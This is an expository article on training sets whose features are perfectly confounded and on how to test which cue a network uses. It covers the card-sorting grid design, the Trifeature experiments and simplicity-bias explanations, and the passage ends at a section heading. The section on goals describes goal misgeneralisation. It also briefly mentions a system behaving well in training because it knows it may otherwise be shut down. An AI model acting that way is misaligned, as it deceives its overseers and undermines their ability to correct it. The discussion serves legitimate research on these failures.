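# Training sets with perfectly confounded features, and how to test which feature a network uses

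## What a perfectly confounded training set is and what it leaves undecided

A perfectly confounded training set is a collection of labelled examples in which two or more properties of the input predict the label equally well. Suppose an experimenter trains an image classifier to sort pictures into class A, where every picture shows a red triangle, and class B, where every picture shows a blue square. Once the classifier sorts all of them correctly, the experimenter shows it a blue triangle. If it answers A, it used shape, and if it answers B, it used colour. Both answers fit the training pictures equally well. Experimenters build such sets on purpose so that the classifier's choice must come from something in the learner rather than the data.

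The label is the answer the experimenter assigns to each example, here A or B. A cue, which many papers call a feature, is any property of the input that can be used to predict the label. Colour and shape are perfectly confounded cues in this set because they always predict the same label and either one alone gives 100% training accuracy. The blue triangle is a conflict image because its cues predict different labels.

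Training pictures come from a training distribution, which fixes how often each kind of picture appears. Testing a classifier on new pictures from the same distribution, as researchers normally do, can't show which rule it uses, because both rules classify every red triangle and blue square correctly. Telling the rules apart requires a test distribution that includes blue triangles or red squares.

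*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from another one. Its toy example is a set of pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the top left or bottom right, and the moons are also smaller, so the pictures can be classified by shape, position or number of white pixels. People use shape. A small fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the class. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, which makes position hard to use, and Geirhos and colleagues expect that design to prevent this shortcut. The rule a network learns from these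 pictures could therefore depend on its architecture.

Calling a feature a "shortcut" implies that somebody wanted the network to use a different one. In the red-triangle set, neither color nor shape is a shortcut until the experimenter says which one the network was meant to learn.

Two networks of the same kind can learn different rules because training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A single number, the seed, fixes both. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general situation as two parameter settings that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Inductive bias (the built-in tendencies of the architecture and the training method) and chance determine which setting training reaches.

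### From cues to goals

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue what their designers intend, care about this because goals can coincide in training just as colours and shapes can. If a proxy goal earns as much reward in training as the intended one, even a correct reward cannot favour the intended one. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for the bad outcome, in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that nobody intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent, a program that learns to act for reward, on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The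 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to explain how misalignment can arise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the condition exact by defining a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if, on every training distribution, both objectives have the same set of optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for acting.

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the blue triangle example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which determined the initial weights and the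 training mazes. Most agents again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the differences between seeds to how screens produce yellow, rather than to some seeds producing colour agents and others shape agents. A screen makes yellow by adding red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel, and one that happened to use the green channel will head for a green line. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted its choice in the original test moderately well (an R² of 0.56). Many agents were therefore probably using neither "yellow" nor "line" as their cue.

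Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite ranking in another maze. They trained agents on goal objects of fixed colour and shape, one object at a time, and then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first, over 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, which is surprising because the agents never had to choose between two objects in training. Shape affected these scores more than colour did. The two results need not contradict each other, since the objects and the mazes differed. In both mazes, an agent could earn the reward by using any property that distinguished the goal from the walls and floor, so training left open even more features the agent might use than a set of red triangles and blue squares does.

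A classifier's behaviour reveals less about its goal than an agent's does. Langosco and colleagues point out that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples. When the CoinRun agent gets past every obstacle but misses the coin, its progress is evidence that it kept its skill, and where it ends up is evidence of the goal it was pursuing. When a classifier puts a blue triangle in class B, that single output doesn't show whether it failed to extract the shape or extracted it and gave it no weight. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the network has no inner representation of the goal. A classifier can meet that definition, but "its goal is to sort by colour" then means little more than "it uses the colour cue".

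Classifier experiments leave out two other features of the alignment problem. One is the case that worries Shah and colleagues most, a system that behaves well in training because it knows that it may otherwise be shut down. The other is the possibility that a system has no stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that longer sequences of reasoning and action made models' errors less consistent, and suggests that advanced systems will often fail on complex tasks in ways that fit no fixed goal. A classifier experiment can help show which cue a network uses when several fit the training data, but it offers little evidence about whether a capable agent has one goal at all.

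### The grid and the diagonal

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues turned the red-triangle case into a general design for deep neural networks (DNNs). They named it the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML), after a clinical test of how flexibly a person can shift from one sorting rule to another. The machine version keeps the idea that several rules can fit the same cards, but involves no shifting between them.

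The experimenter picks $K$ cues and gives each the same number of values, $L$, to keep conditions similar. Each combination of values is a cell in a grid of $L^K$ cells. Here $c$ denotes a cell, $c_k$ is the value of cue $k$ in that cell, and $X_c$ is a random image from it. The image is random because everything except the chosen cues, such as position, varies freely within the cell.

The same grid supports $K$ different tasks. The dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains all the cells in equal shares and labels each image with the value of cue $k$, so that $\mathcal{D}_{\text{colour}}$ is a colour task and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{shape}}$ a shape task. The diagonal training set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{diag}}$ contains only the cells in which all cues have the same index, and there the tasks agree about every label. With two cues and three values the grid looks like this:

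| | triangle (1) | square (2) | circle (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red (1) | label 1, in training | colour 1, shape 2 | colour 1, shape 3 |
| blue (2) | colour 2, shape 1 | label 2, in training | colour 2, shape 3 |
| green (3) | colour 3, shape 1 | colour 3, shape 2 | label 3, in training |

With more cues, one well-chosen conflict image can still show which cue a network uses. Scimeca and colleagues give the example of a small blue triangle, shown to a network trained on a set where "small" goes with label 1, "triangle" with label 2 and "blue" with label 3. An answer of 1 suggests that the network uses scale, 2 shape and 3 colour.

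A single image is thin evidence, so they average over the grid. The unbiased accuracy of a network $f$ for cue $k$ is its accuracy over all cells when cue $k$ alone defines the right answer:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{c} P\big(f(X_c) = c_k\big)$$

(The paper prints the exponent as a lowercase $k$, but it must be $K$, the number of cues, because the grid has $L^K$ cells.) Every network has $K$ such scores, one per cue, all computed from the same set of answers to the same images.

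### Why a network can be perfect on only one cue

Scimeca and colleagues state without proof that a network with a score of 1 on one cue must score exactly $1/L$ on every other. It can be proved by counting cells. The score $\mathrm{acc}_k(f)$ is an average of $L^K$ probabilities, so it equals 1 only if each of them equals 1, which means that the network outputs the value of cue $k$ with probability 1 in every cell. When scored on another cue $m$, that network is right only in the cells where cues $k$ and $m$ have the same value. There are $L$ choices for the shared value and $L^{K-2}$ for the values of the remaining $K-2$ cues, which makes $L^{K-1}$ matching cells out of $L^K$, so the score on cue $m$ is $1/L$.

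With two cues, a pure-colour network's shape accuracy of $1/L$ equals chance, but its answers are not random. It gets the $L$ diagonal cells right for shape, because colour and shape agree there, and every other cell wrong, so its shape accuracy on conflict images alone is zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that presents the same design, advises labelling off-diagonal samples by each cue and expecting near-random accuracy on the cues that the network did not learn. For two cues, that expectation holds only if the test set also includes the diagonal images.

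Let $\Theta_{\text{colour}}$ be the solution set of $\mathcal{D}_{\text{colour}}$, meaning the set of all weight settings with zero loss on it, where loss is the non-negative penalty that training is designed to reduce. $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ are defined in the same way. Because the loss on a dataset is the average of the non-negative losses on its cells, it is zero only if the loss on every cell is zero. The solution set of a dataset is therefore the intersection of the solution sets of its cells, and adding a cell cannot enlarge it.

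The diagonal cells, with their labels, all belong to $\mathcal{D}_{\text{colour}}$, so any setting that solves the colour task also solves the diagonal set. The same is true for shape, so $\Theta_{\text{colour}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ both lie inside $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$. They cannot overlap, because a setting in both would have to output 2 for a blue triangle, since blue has value 2, and also output 1, since triangle has value 1.

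Real training never reaches a loss of exactly zero, so Scimeca and colleagues allow a small tolerance. The solutions to the two tasks still remain separate. With two cues, a prediction can be correct for both on a diagonal cell but for only one on any other cell, so the two accuracies can add up to at most $1 + 1/L$, or 4/3 with three values per cue. In that case, a network could approximately solve both tasks only if the tolerance allowed an error rate of at least a third on one of them.

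Training on the diagonal set therefore produces some solution in $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$, but the training labels don't determine which one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this underspecification and concludes that, without knowledge of the later task, no method can reliably generalise from a diagonal set to images in which the cues disagree. The task could always be defined afterwards by a cue other than the one the network adopted. The textbook adds that conference papers often claim to have achieved such generalisation, usually with the help of some hidden extra information.

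### Counting the rules that fit

Rules that combine colour and shape can also fit the training set. In the opening example, each of the two conflict cells, the blue triangle and the red square, could belong to either class, so four rules fit. One uses only colour and one uses only shape. Another puts anything red or triangular in class A, and the last puts anything blue or square in class B.

With three values per cue, the grid has nine cells, and training fixes the answer in three of them. Each of the other six has three possible answers, so $3^6 = 729$ rules fit the training set perfectly. Exactly two are pure, one following colour in all six cells and the other following shape. Another 62 always give an answer that one of the two cues supports but switch between cues from cell to cell ($2^6 = 64$ including the pure rules). The remaining 665 give an answer that neither cue supports in at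 least one cell, such as "circle" for a blue triangle. A rule drawn at random from the 729 would score on average 5/9, or about 56%, on colour and the same on shape, which is part of why mixed rules are awkward to score. Adding a third cue with three values raises the count to $3^{24}$, about 282 billion, of which three are pure.

Even these numbers are too low, because they treat a cell as a single input. A real cell holds many images, and a network could respond to some difference among them that the experimenter never labelled. One example is the white pixels in the star-and-moon set.

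The count also misleads in the opposite direction, because it is not a probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, start from the same arithmetic. With $C$ classes and $|T|$ inputs outside the training set, $C^{|T|}$ functions fit the training set perfectly. They studied functions that map seven binary digits to one. Training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit (roughly $2 \times 10^{19}$). A learner that picks uniformly among those does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Neural networks do far better when the target function is simple.

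Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the weights, because a network with random weights expresses simple functions much more often than complicated ones. The probability of expressing a function $f$ is at most roughly $2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$, where $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximates the length of the function's shortest description and $a$ and $b$ are constants. In networks with one type of unit, they weakened this tendency by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, and the networks then generalised worse on simple targets with the same amount of training data.

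The rule "answer with the colour" has a shorter description than a rule with six unrelated exceptions. The two pure rules should therefore turn up far more often than 2 times in 729. This is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest cue that suffices. Whether colour or shape is the simpler cue depends on the images and the network, so Scimeca and colleagues had to measure it. Their networks mostly relied on colour.

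### When the cues sometimes disagree

In most real datasets, features are only partially correlated. Cows usually stand on grass, but some stand on beaches. A cue's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label in the training set, and under partial correlation at least one cue has a predictivity below 100%. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) varies the correlation between shape and colour in images with ten shapes and ten colours. At a setting of 0.5, half of the triangles are red and the rest take other colours at random. At 0.1, shape and colour are unrelated, and at 1 they are perfectly confounded.

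If the correlation between the two cues is below 1, the wrong cue predicts the wrong label for some training examples. Suppose the labels follow shape and 5% of the images are off the diagonal. The pure-colour rule then gets 5% of the training set wrong, and each error pushes the weights away from that rule. Including a single off-diagonal cell, labelled by shape, cuts the 729 rules to 243. This eliminates pure colour, but not "go by colour, except in that one cell". Pure shape is the only remaining rule only when all six off-diagonal cells are included.

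In practice, a few such examples can have a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) retrained image classifiers that relied on a patch added to the picture, using 50 relevant counterexamples mixed with replayed data. The share of test images on which the patch changed the answer fell from 0.335 to about 0.101. This drop was 0.146 larger than the drop from 50 matched images without the patch, and it was larger in all five seeds.

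A few examples that separate the features may also not be enough to determine which one is learned. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this problem in agents, such as a mouse looking for cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. They call a level non-distinguishing, the counterpart of a diagonal cell, if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best. A training method that can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best return can therefore stop at this policy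 whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. This requires distinguishing levels with correct rewards, and a strictly diagonal set has no distinguishing levels.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a small two-layer network. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the XOR function), and a third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. They prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 where the shortcut matches the label and to 0 where it does not, even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. Near-perfect correlation can thus act much like perfect correlation. They also have preliminary evidence that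 when $\lambda$ stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR as well, without losing the shortcut.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks did better on conflict images if texture had been visible but less predictive early in training. Degrading the texture was not enough if it still predicted the label, and later training on shortcut-rich data quickly undid the benefit.

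A more predictive shortcut does not always make a network rely on it more. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained models to predict whether the sum of a list of numbers is odd or even, where the shortcut was whether the largest number is odd or even. Raising the shortcut's agreement with the label from 0.50, where it carries no information, to 0.90 made robust generalisation substantially more likely, though only in models with sufficient capacity. The proposed reason is that the model soon fits the examples where the shortcut matches the label, after which they contribute almost no gradient, presumably leaving the exceptions to drive the rest of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe a similar fading of the majority's influence, but in their setting it slows learning and the harder cue stays suppressed. One difference is that their share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the problem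 grows, while in the parity task at least one example in ten was always an exception.

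## Objects that vary in colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen built an image set called Trifeature to control exactly how colour, shape and texture relate to the label. Each image shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, so there are 1,000 possible combinations.

Hermann and Lampinen draw the shape inside a 128 by 128 pixel square, rotate it by a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way, and place it at a random position fully inside a 224 by 224 pixel image. They then apply a texture, at its own random angle, and a colour. They made 100 versions of every combination, for a pool of 100,000 images. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024), which reuses the set, gives solid, stripes and grid as examples of the textures.

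A network can't recognise a triangle by checking a fixed set of pixels, because the triangle's position and angle vary. Texture is a more local cue than shape, since a patch of at most 10 by 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart, while recognising a shape usually means relating distant parts of its outline.

### Tying two cues together

Hermann and Lampinen confound shape with colour by randomly assigning each shape a partner colour, such as red for triangles and orange for trapezoids. Each object has its shape's partner colour with probability $p$ and one of the remaining colours otherwise. The value of $p$ ranges from 0.1 (chance level with ten colours) to 1 (perfect confounding). Texture varies independently of both shape and colour. The same procedure can confound shape with texture while colour varies independently.

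Training images contain only seven of the ten values of each cue. The experimenters keep the other three for validation images, used to check progress during training. For example, a network learning to name textures is validated on shapes and colours it has never seen, so it can't succeed by memorising combinations such as "striped red triangle". When $p = 1$, a new colour would require a new shape, so presumably only the irrelevant third cue takes new values.

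The validation images keep the same pairing as the training images. Hermann and Lampinen say that dropping it would also have been reasonable, but doing so could have changed the experiment. They trained each network for 90 passes through the data and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. If the validation set had included blue triangles labelled by shape, this selection would have favoured versions that use shape, so the choice of cue would no longer have come from the network alone.

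A perfectly confounded training set has 4,900 images. This is the most the pool can supply, because there are seven tied pairs, seven values of the free cue and 100 versions of each combination.

### What the networks stored

Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet (a 2012 design whose last few layers are fully connected) and the much deeper ResNet-50. They fixed the initial weights across experiments and repeated the training on five splits of the data. The spread between runs therefore reflects which values they held out, and is a poor measure of how much the results depend on the random seed.

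To find out what a network stores, the researchers froze its weights and trained a decoder, a single linear layer that predicts a cue's value from the network's activations (the outputs of its internal units). A cue's decodability is the accuracy of this decoder. With seven possible values, random guessing is 14.3% accurate. They trained the decoders on images with uncorrelated cues, because otherwise a shape decoder could have used colour to predict shape.

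Even untrained networks, with random weights, carried a good deal of information about the cues. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. In every layer examined, colour was the most decodable cue, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to name one cue while the other two were irrelevant made that cue more decodable, unless it was already at the maximum. The irrelevant cues became less decodable than in the untrained network but stayed above chance.

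When two features were perfectly confounded, one was always much more decodable than the other. With shape and colour confounded, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet's activations, and shape much less well. With shape and texture confounded, shape was more decodable. ResNet-50 produced the same two rankings. Hermann and Lampinen never confounded colour with texture, so the ranking of colour above texture is an inference from the other two pairs.

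Training sometimes made the less decodable of two cues harder to decode than in an untrained network, even though both cues predicted the label perfectly. This happened to shape when it was paired with colour, in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer and near the output of ResNet-50. It also happened to texture when it was paired with shape, in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Irrelevant cues had lost decodability in the same way.

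All of these Trifeature preferences are differences in decodability. They don't establish which feature a network uses, because a network can store a cue without using it. Hermann and Lampinen did not test how the networks classified images with conflicting features, such as blue triangles.

They conclude that examining an untrained network can predict, with little compute, which cue it will favour. The cues ranked in the same order of decodability before and after training for both tied pairs and both architectures, and again in their experiments with binary vectors. However, both rankings measure decodability, so colour would still have been the most decodable cue afterwards if training had changed nothing. The suppression is better evidence than the ranking because it shows that training made a fully predictive cue harder to decode.

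In further runs, one cue always determined the label and a second was correlated with the label, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The second cue generally stayed at its untrained level or fell below it. The drop was about the same across most of the range, so a stronger correlation did little to preserve a cue that wasn't needed to predict the label. The second cue rose slightly above its untrained level only at $p = 0.9$.

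One of Hermann and Lampinen's reviewers opposed publication because the three cues were not equally difficult. A program can identify a colour from a single pixel, but identifying a texture requires statistics over a patch, so the reviewer thought anyone could have predicted the results without training a network. Another reviewer noted that blurring an image would harm texture and shape more than colour. In a reply published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Hermann and Lampinen agreed that colour is easier, but said they were studying what networks represent when several cues predict the label, whatever those cues are.

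The experiment supports the general claim that a network tends to use whichever cue is easier to extract before training. Its ranking of colour, shape and texture depends on the particular colours, shapes and textures in the set, so the ranking can't be generalised to those three features as a whole.

The ranking of shape over texture is especially fragile. A third reviewer observed that it seems to contradict earlier findings that networks trained on photographs prefer texture. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* also found the reverse order, using synthetic images of four shapes and four textures. On conflict images, a small convolutional network chose the texture answer 88% of the time. A small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine them, chose it 94% of the time. The training labels followed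 shape, so the networks' preference for texture cannot be due to texture predicting the labels better.

### The card-sorting experiments

Scimeca and colleagues did count answers when they applied their diagonal design to DSprites, a set of small images of simple figures on a black background. The figures vary in shape, scale, orientation and position. The researchers added four colours, which brought the total to 2,949,120 images, and merged orientations that look identical, such as a square before and after a quarter turn. Because DSprites has only three shapes, they used three values each of colour, scale, shape and orientation, and let position vary freely. This gives a grid of $3^4 = 81$ cells, of which the training set covers three.

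They also used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. The labels distinguish only two genders, so each cue had two values, and the training set covered two of the eight possible combinations.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer on both sets, with ten random initialisations of each. In DSprites, the fully connected network and the transformer relied almost entirely on colour. Their unbiased accuracy was close to 100% for colour and close to a third for each of the other cues, the values that a rule using only colour would give. ResNet-20 also relied most on colour, but less completely, and scale, shape and orientation had some influence on its answers, in that order. When they removed colour from the set of tied cues, the networks relied most on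 scale.

These behavioural results support the ranking of colour above shape that Hermann and Lampinen found by decoding. They can't show whether shape or texture ranks higher, because DSprites has no texture cue.

The results for faces were less clear. All three architectures favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, although the fully connected network varied somewhat more between runs. The networks classified the diagonal faces perfectly, but no single labelled cue could explain that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

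A network that combines the labelled cues could produce a similar pattern. Suppose it follows the majority of ethnicity, gender and age. It classifies every diagonal face correctly, because all three cues agree there. Over the whole grid, each cue is outvoted in only two of the eight cells, so the network scores 75% on each. High diagonal accuracy with no dominant cue therefore does not prove that a hidden cue exists. A hidden cue is still plausible with real photographs, since hair or image quality could differ between the two training groups.

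In a follow-up, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 copies of another network, ResNet-18, on each diagonal set. All 100 leaned towards colour in DSprites and towards ethnicity in UTKFace. In a third set, of celebrity photographs with pale skin tied to oval faces, all 100 leaned towards pale skin. These totals assign each network to the cue on which it was most accurate, so a slight lean counts as much as total reliance.

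They then rewarded the networks for disagreeing with one another on extra, unlabelled images in which the cues no longer coincided. Under every version of the reward, at least 84% of the networks still leaned towards colour and at least 62% towards ethnicity. Training can reach solutions based on other cues, but it rarely did, even with this reward.

### The explanation from the space of weights

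Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation of the preference for colour in the loss surface, which assigns a loss to every setting of a network's weights. Low points on this surface are minima, and a minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They argue that simple cues need only simple functions, and that simple functions occupy more of the space of weights, as in the work of Mingard and colleagues on random networks. On this account, training is more likely to end at a solution that uses a simple cue.

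Testing this requires networks that rely on the less popular cues, which ordinary training on the diagonal set almost never produces. Scimeca and colleagues obtained them by training on the full grid with labels for one cue at a time. They trained networks on the popular cues in the same way, to keep the amount of data equal, and compared the resulting ResNet-20 networks in several ways.

For flatness, they plotted the loss on the diagonal images along two random directions around each solution. The surface was wide and flat around the colour solution and narrow and steep around the orientation one. They also estimated the average curvature around a weight setting $\theta$ as

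$$\kappa \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon r)\big] - \mathcal{L}(\theta)\Big),$$

where $r$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. In words, they took a step in each of 100 random directions and measured how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rose on average.

The researchers estimated the volume of each solution's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training leads back to the same cue. They pushed the weights away from a solution by increasing distances, retrained for 50 passes, and recorded when the network stopped using the original cue. Networks pushed away from a shape, scale or orientation solution shifted to colour as the distance grew, while those pushed away from a colour solution returned to colour even from far away.

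They also joined pairs of solutions with a curve along which the diagonal loss stayed close to zero. On the curve from colour to orientation, the networks used colour except close to the orientation end.

The measure of simplicity starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a cue, Scimeca and colleagues define it as the complexity of the simplest function that labels the training images almost perfectly:

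$$K(\text{cue}) = \min_{f\,:\,\mathcal{L}(f) < \delta} K(f),$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowed loss. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they replaced $K(f)$ with a count of parameters. They trained ResNet-20 networks of different widths on each DSprites cue and looked for the smallest one with a training error below 1%.

| DSprites cue | Place in order of preference | Place in order of basin size | Parameters needed |
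|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

### How well the explanation holds up

The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly. This is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence, since four cues have only 24 possible orders and the match could be chance. Scimeca and colleagues did not count parameters for the faces.

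Basin size matches the networks' preferences less well, because shape has a larger basin than scale but the networks preferred scale. On the faces, the order of basin sizes matches the order of preference, but the retrained networks did not clearly settle on any cue. Flatness also has an exception, because the surface was steeper around the gender solution than around the age solution, although the networks preferred gender. Flatness therefore separates the most and least preferred cues in DSprites but doesn't reliably rank the cues.

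Measuring flatness in the space of weights also has a general problem. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that such measures can change when the parameters change but the network still computes the same function. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's answers the same. However, the loss now responds differently to a small change in each of those weights.

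Volume is even harder to measure. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. If $r(u)$ is the distance from the network to the edge of the region in direction $u$, and $n$ is the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^n$ over all directions. Because of the exponent, the directions in which the region extends furthest contribute far more to this average than the others. With 273,000 weights, extending the region by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by about $10^{1180}$.

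Random sampling will almost certainly miss the rare long directions that dominate this average. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simple estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small, and they improve it by sampling flatter directions more often. Scimeca and colleagues show that colour solutions are robust and easy to reach, but not that they are more numerous. Their pushes and curves explore only a tiny part of the space, and basins of attraction are not the same as regions of low loss.

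Scherlis and Belrose offer some support for the wider idea. They found that overfitted networks, which generalise badly, occupied smaller regions than networks that generalise well, but they did not compare colour solutions with shape solutions.

Even an exact volume might not predict which solution training finds. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks whose weights can take only two values. They estimated how well these networks perform when their weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, a typical random solution classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent, the usual method of training in small steps that reduce error. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent therefore favours some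 solutions more than their share of the volume would predict, though the accuracy gap generally shrank as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues regard large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate cause.

The definition of "simple" remains a weak point. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that the result on random networks uses a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity based on a file-compression algorithm, and that any predictor has a simplicity bias under some measure of description length. The claim that networks prefer simple cues is therefore informative only if simplicity is measured independently of that preference. The parameter counts are partly independent, because each comes from a task with a single cue. But they come from training the same kind of network, so they also reflect how readily a ResNet learns the cue. They measure what this field calls availability,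 which is how easily a given learner can extract a cue, apart from how well the cue predicts the label.

### Predicting the winner in advance

Later papers have mostly used Trifeature for other purposes. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) used it to study which cues a network loses when it learns to tell images apart without labels, and *SynCo* (2026) paired its images to study learning from two inputs at once. The 2026 work most relevant to cue choice tested the explanation instead of repeating the original experiments.

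Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea of description length into a numerical prediction. A network should adopt the rule $q$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(q) + N\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $L(q)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last factor is the average number of bits needed to specify the right label $y$ for an image $x$, given the rule's prediction. They estimate $L(q)$ by training a network on data in which only one cue is informative and adding up the extra loss it incurs before it has learned the rule. A simple cue, on this measure, is one that a network learns from few examples.

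They tested the prediction on coloured digits whose cues differed in reliability. Across their experiments, the amount of data at which networks switched from one cue to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amount. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

When cues are perfectly confounded, each one predicts every label, so the formula's second term is the same for all of them and only $L(q)$ differs. The network should therefore use the cue that is easier to learn, however much diagonal data it is trained on. The experiments of Marty and colleagues don't cover this case, but it would be easy to test by measuring how quickly a network learns each cue alone and then training it on the diagonal set.

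Two other papers explain which feature a network learns by looking at the images and the untrained network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn whatever accounts for most of the variation in the raw pixels, which is colour in its example of coloured digits. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. Each eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of outputs over the training images, and has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In very wide networks trained on squared error, the error along pattern $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the error along the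 slower pattern remains when the error along the faster one has fallen to 1%.

Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts such as backgrounds and colours matched the patterns that networks learn fastest. Like untrained decodability, these patterns can be measured before training. In most of the study's training sets, though, the cues agreed in about 95% of images, and the argument from learning speed has to change when they always agree. On a diagonal set, "label by colour" and "label by shape" give the same outputs for every training image, so they are one pattern and the network learns both at the same speed.

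The kernel can still favour one of the confounded features on a conflict image, because the image may be more similar to some training images than to others. In a wide linear network, the similarity between two images is proportional to the product of their pixel values, summed over all pixels and colour channels. A pure blue triangle on a black background has zero similarity to every pure red triangle, because they share no active colour channel. If the network trained on red triangles and blue squares, only the blue squares can influence its answer for the blue triangle.

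## Digits joined to photographs, and their numerical counterparts

Colour and shape have no common scale of difficulty, so it is hard to say how much simpler one is than the other. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by making cues out of plain numbers, which let them put a number on each cue's complexity. (A different Shah wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*.) They also built a picture version of the design by joining handwritten digits to photographs.

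### Bands on a line

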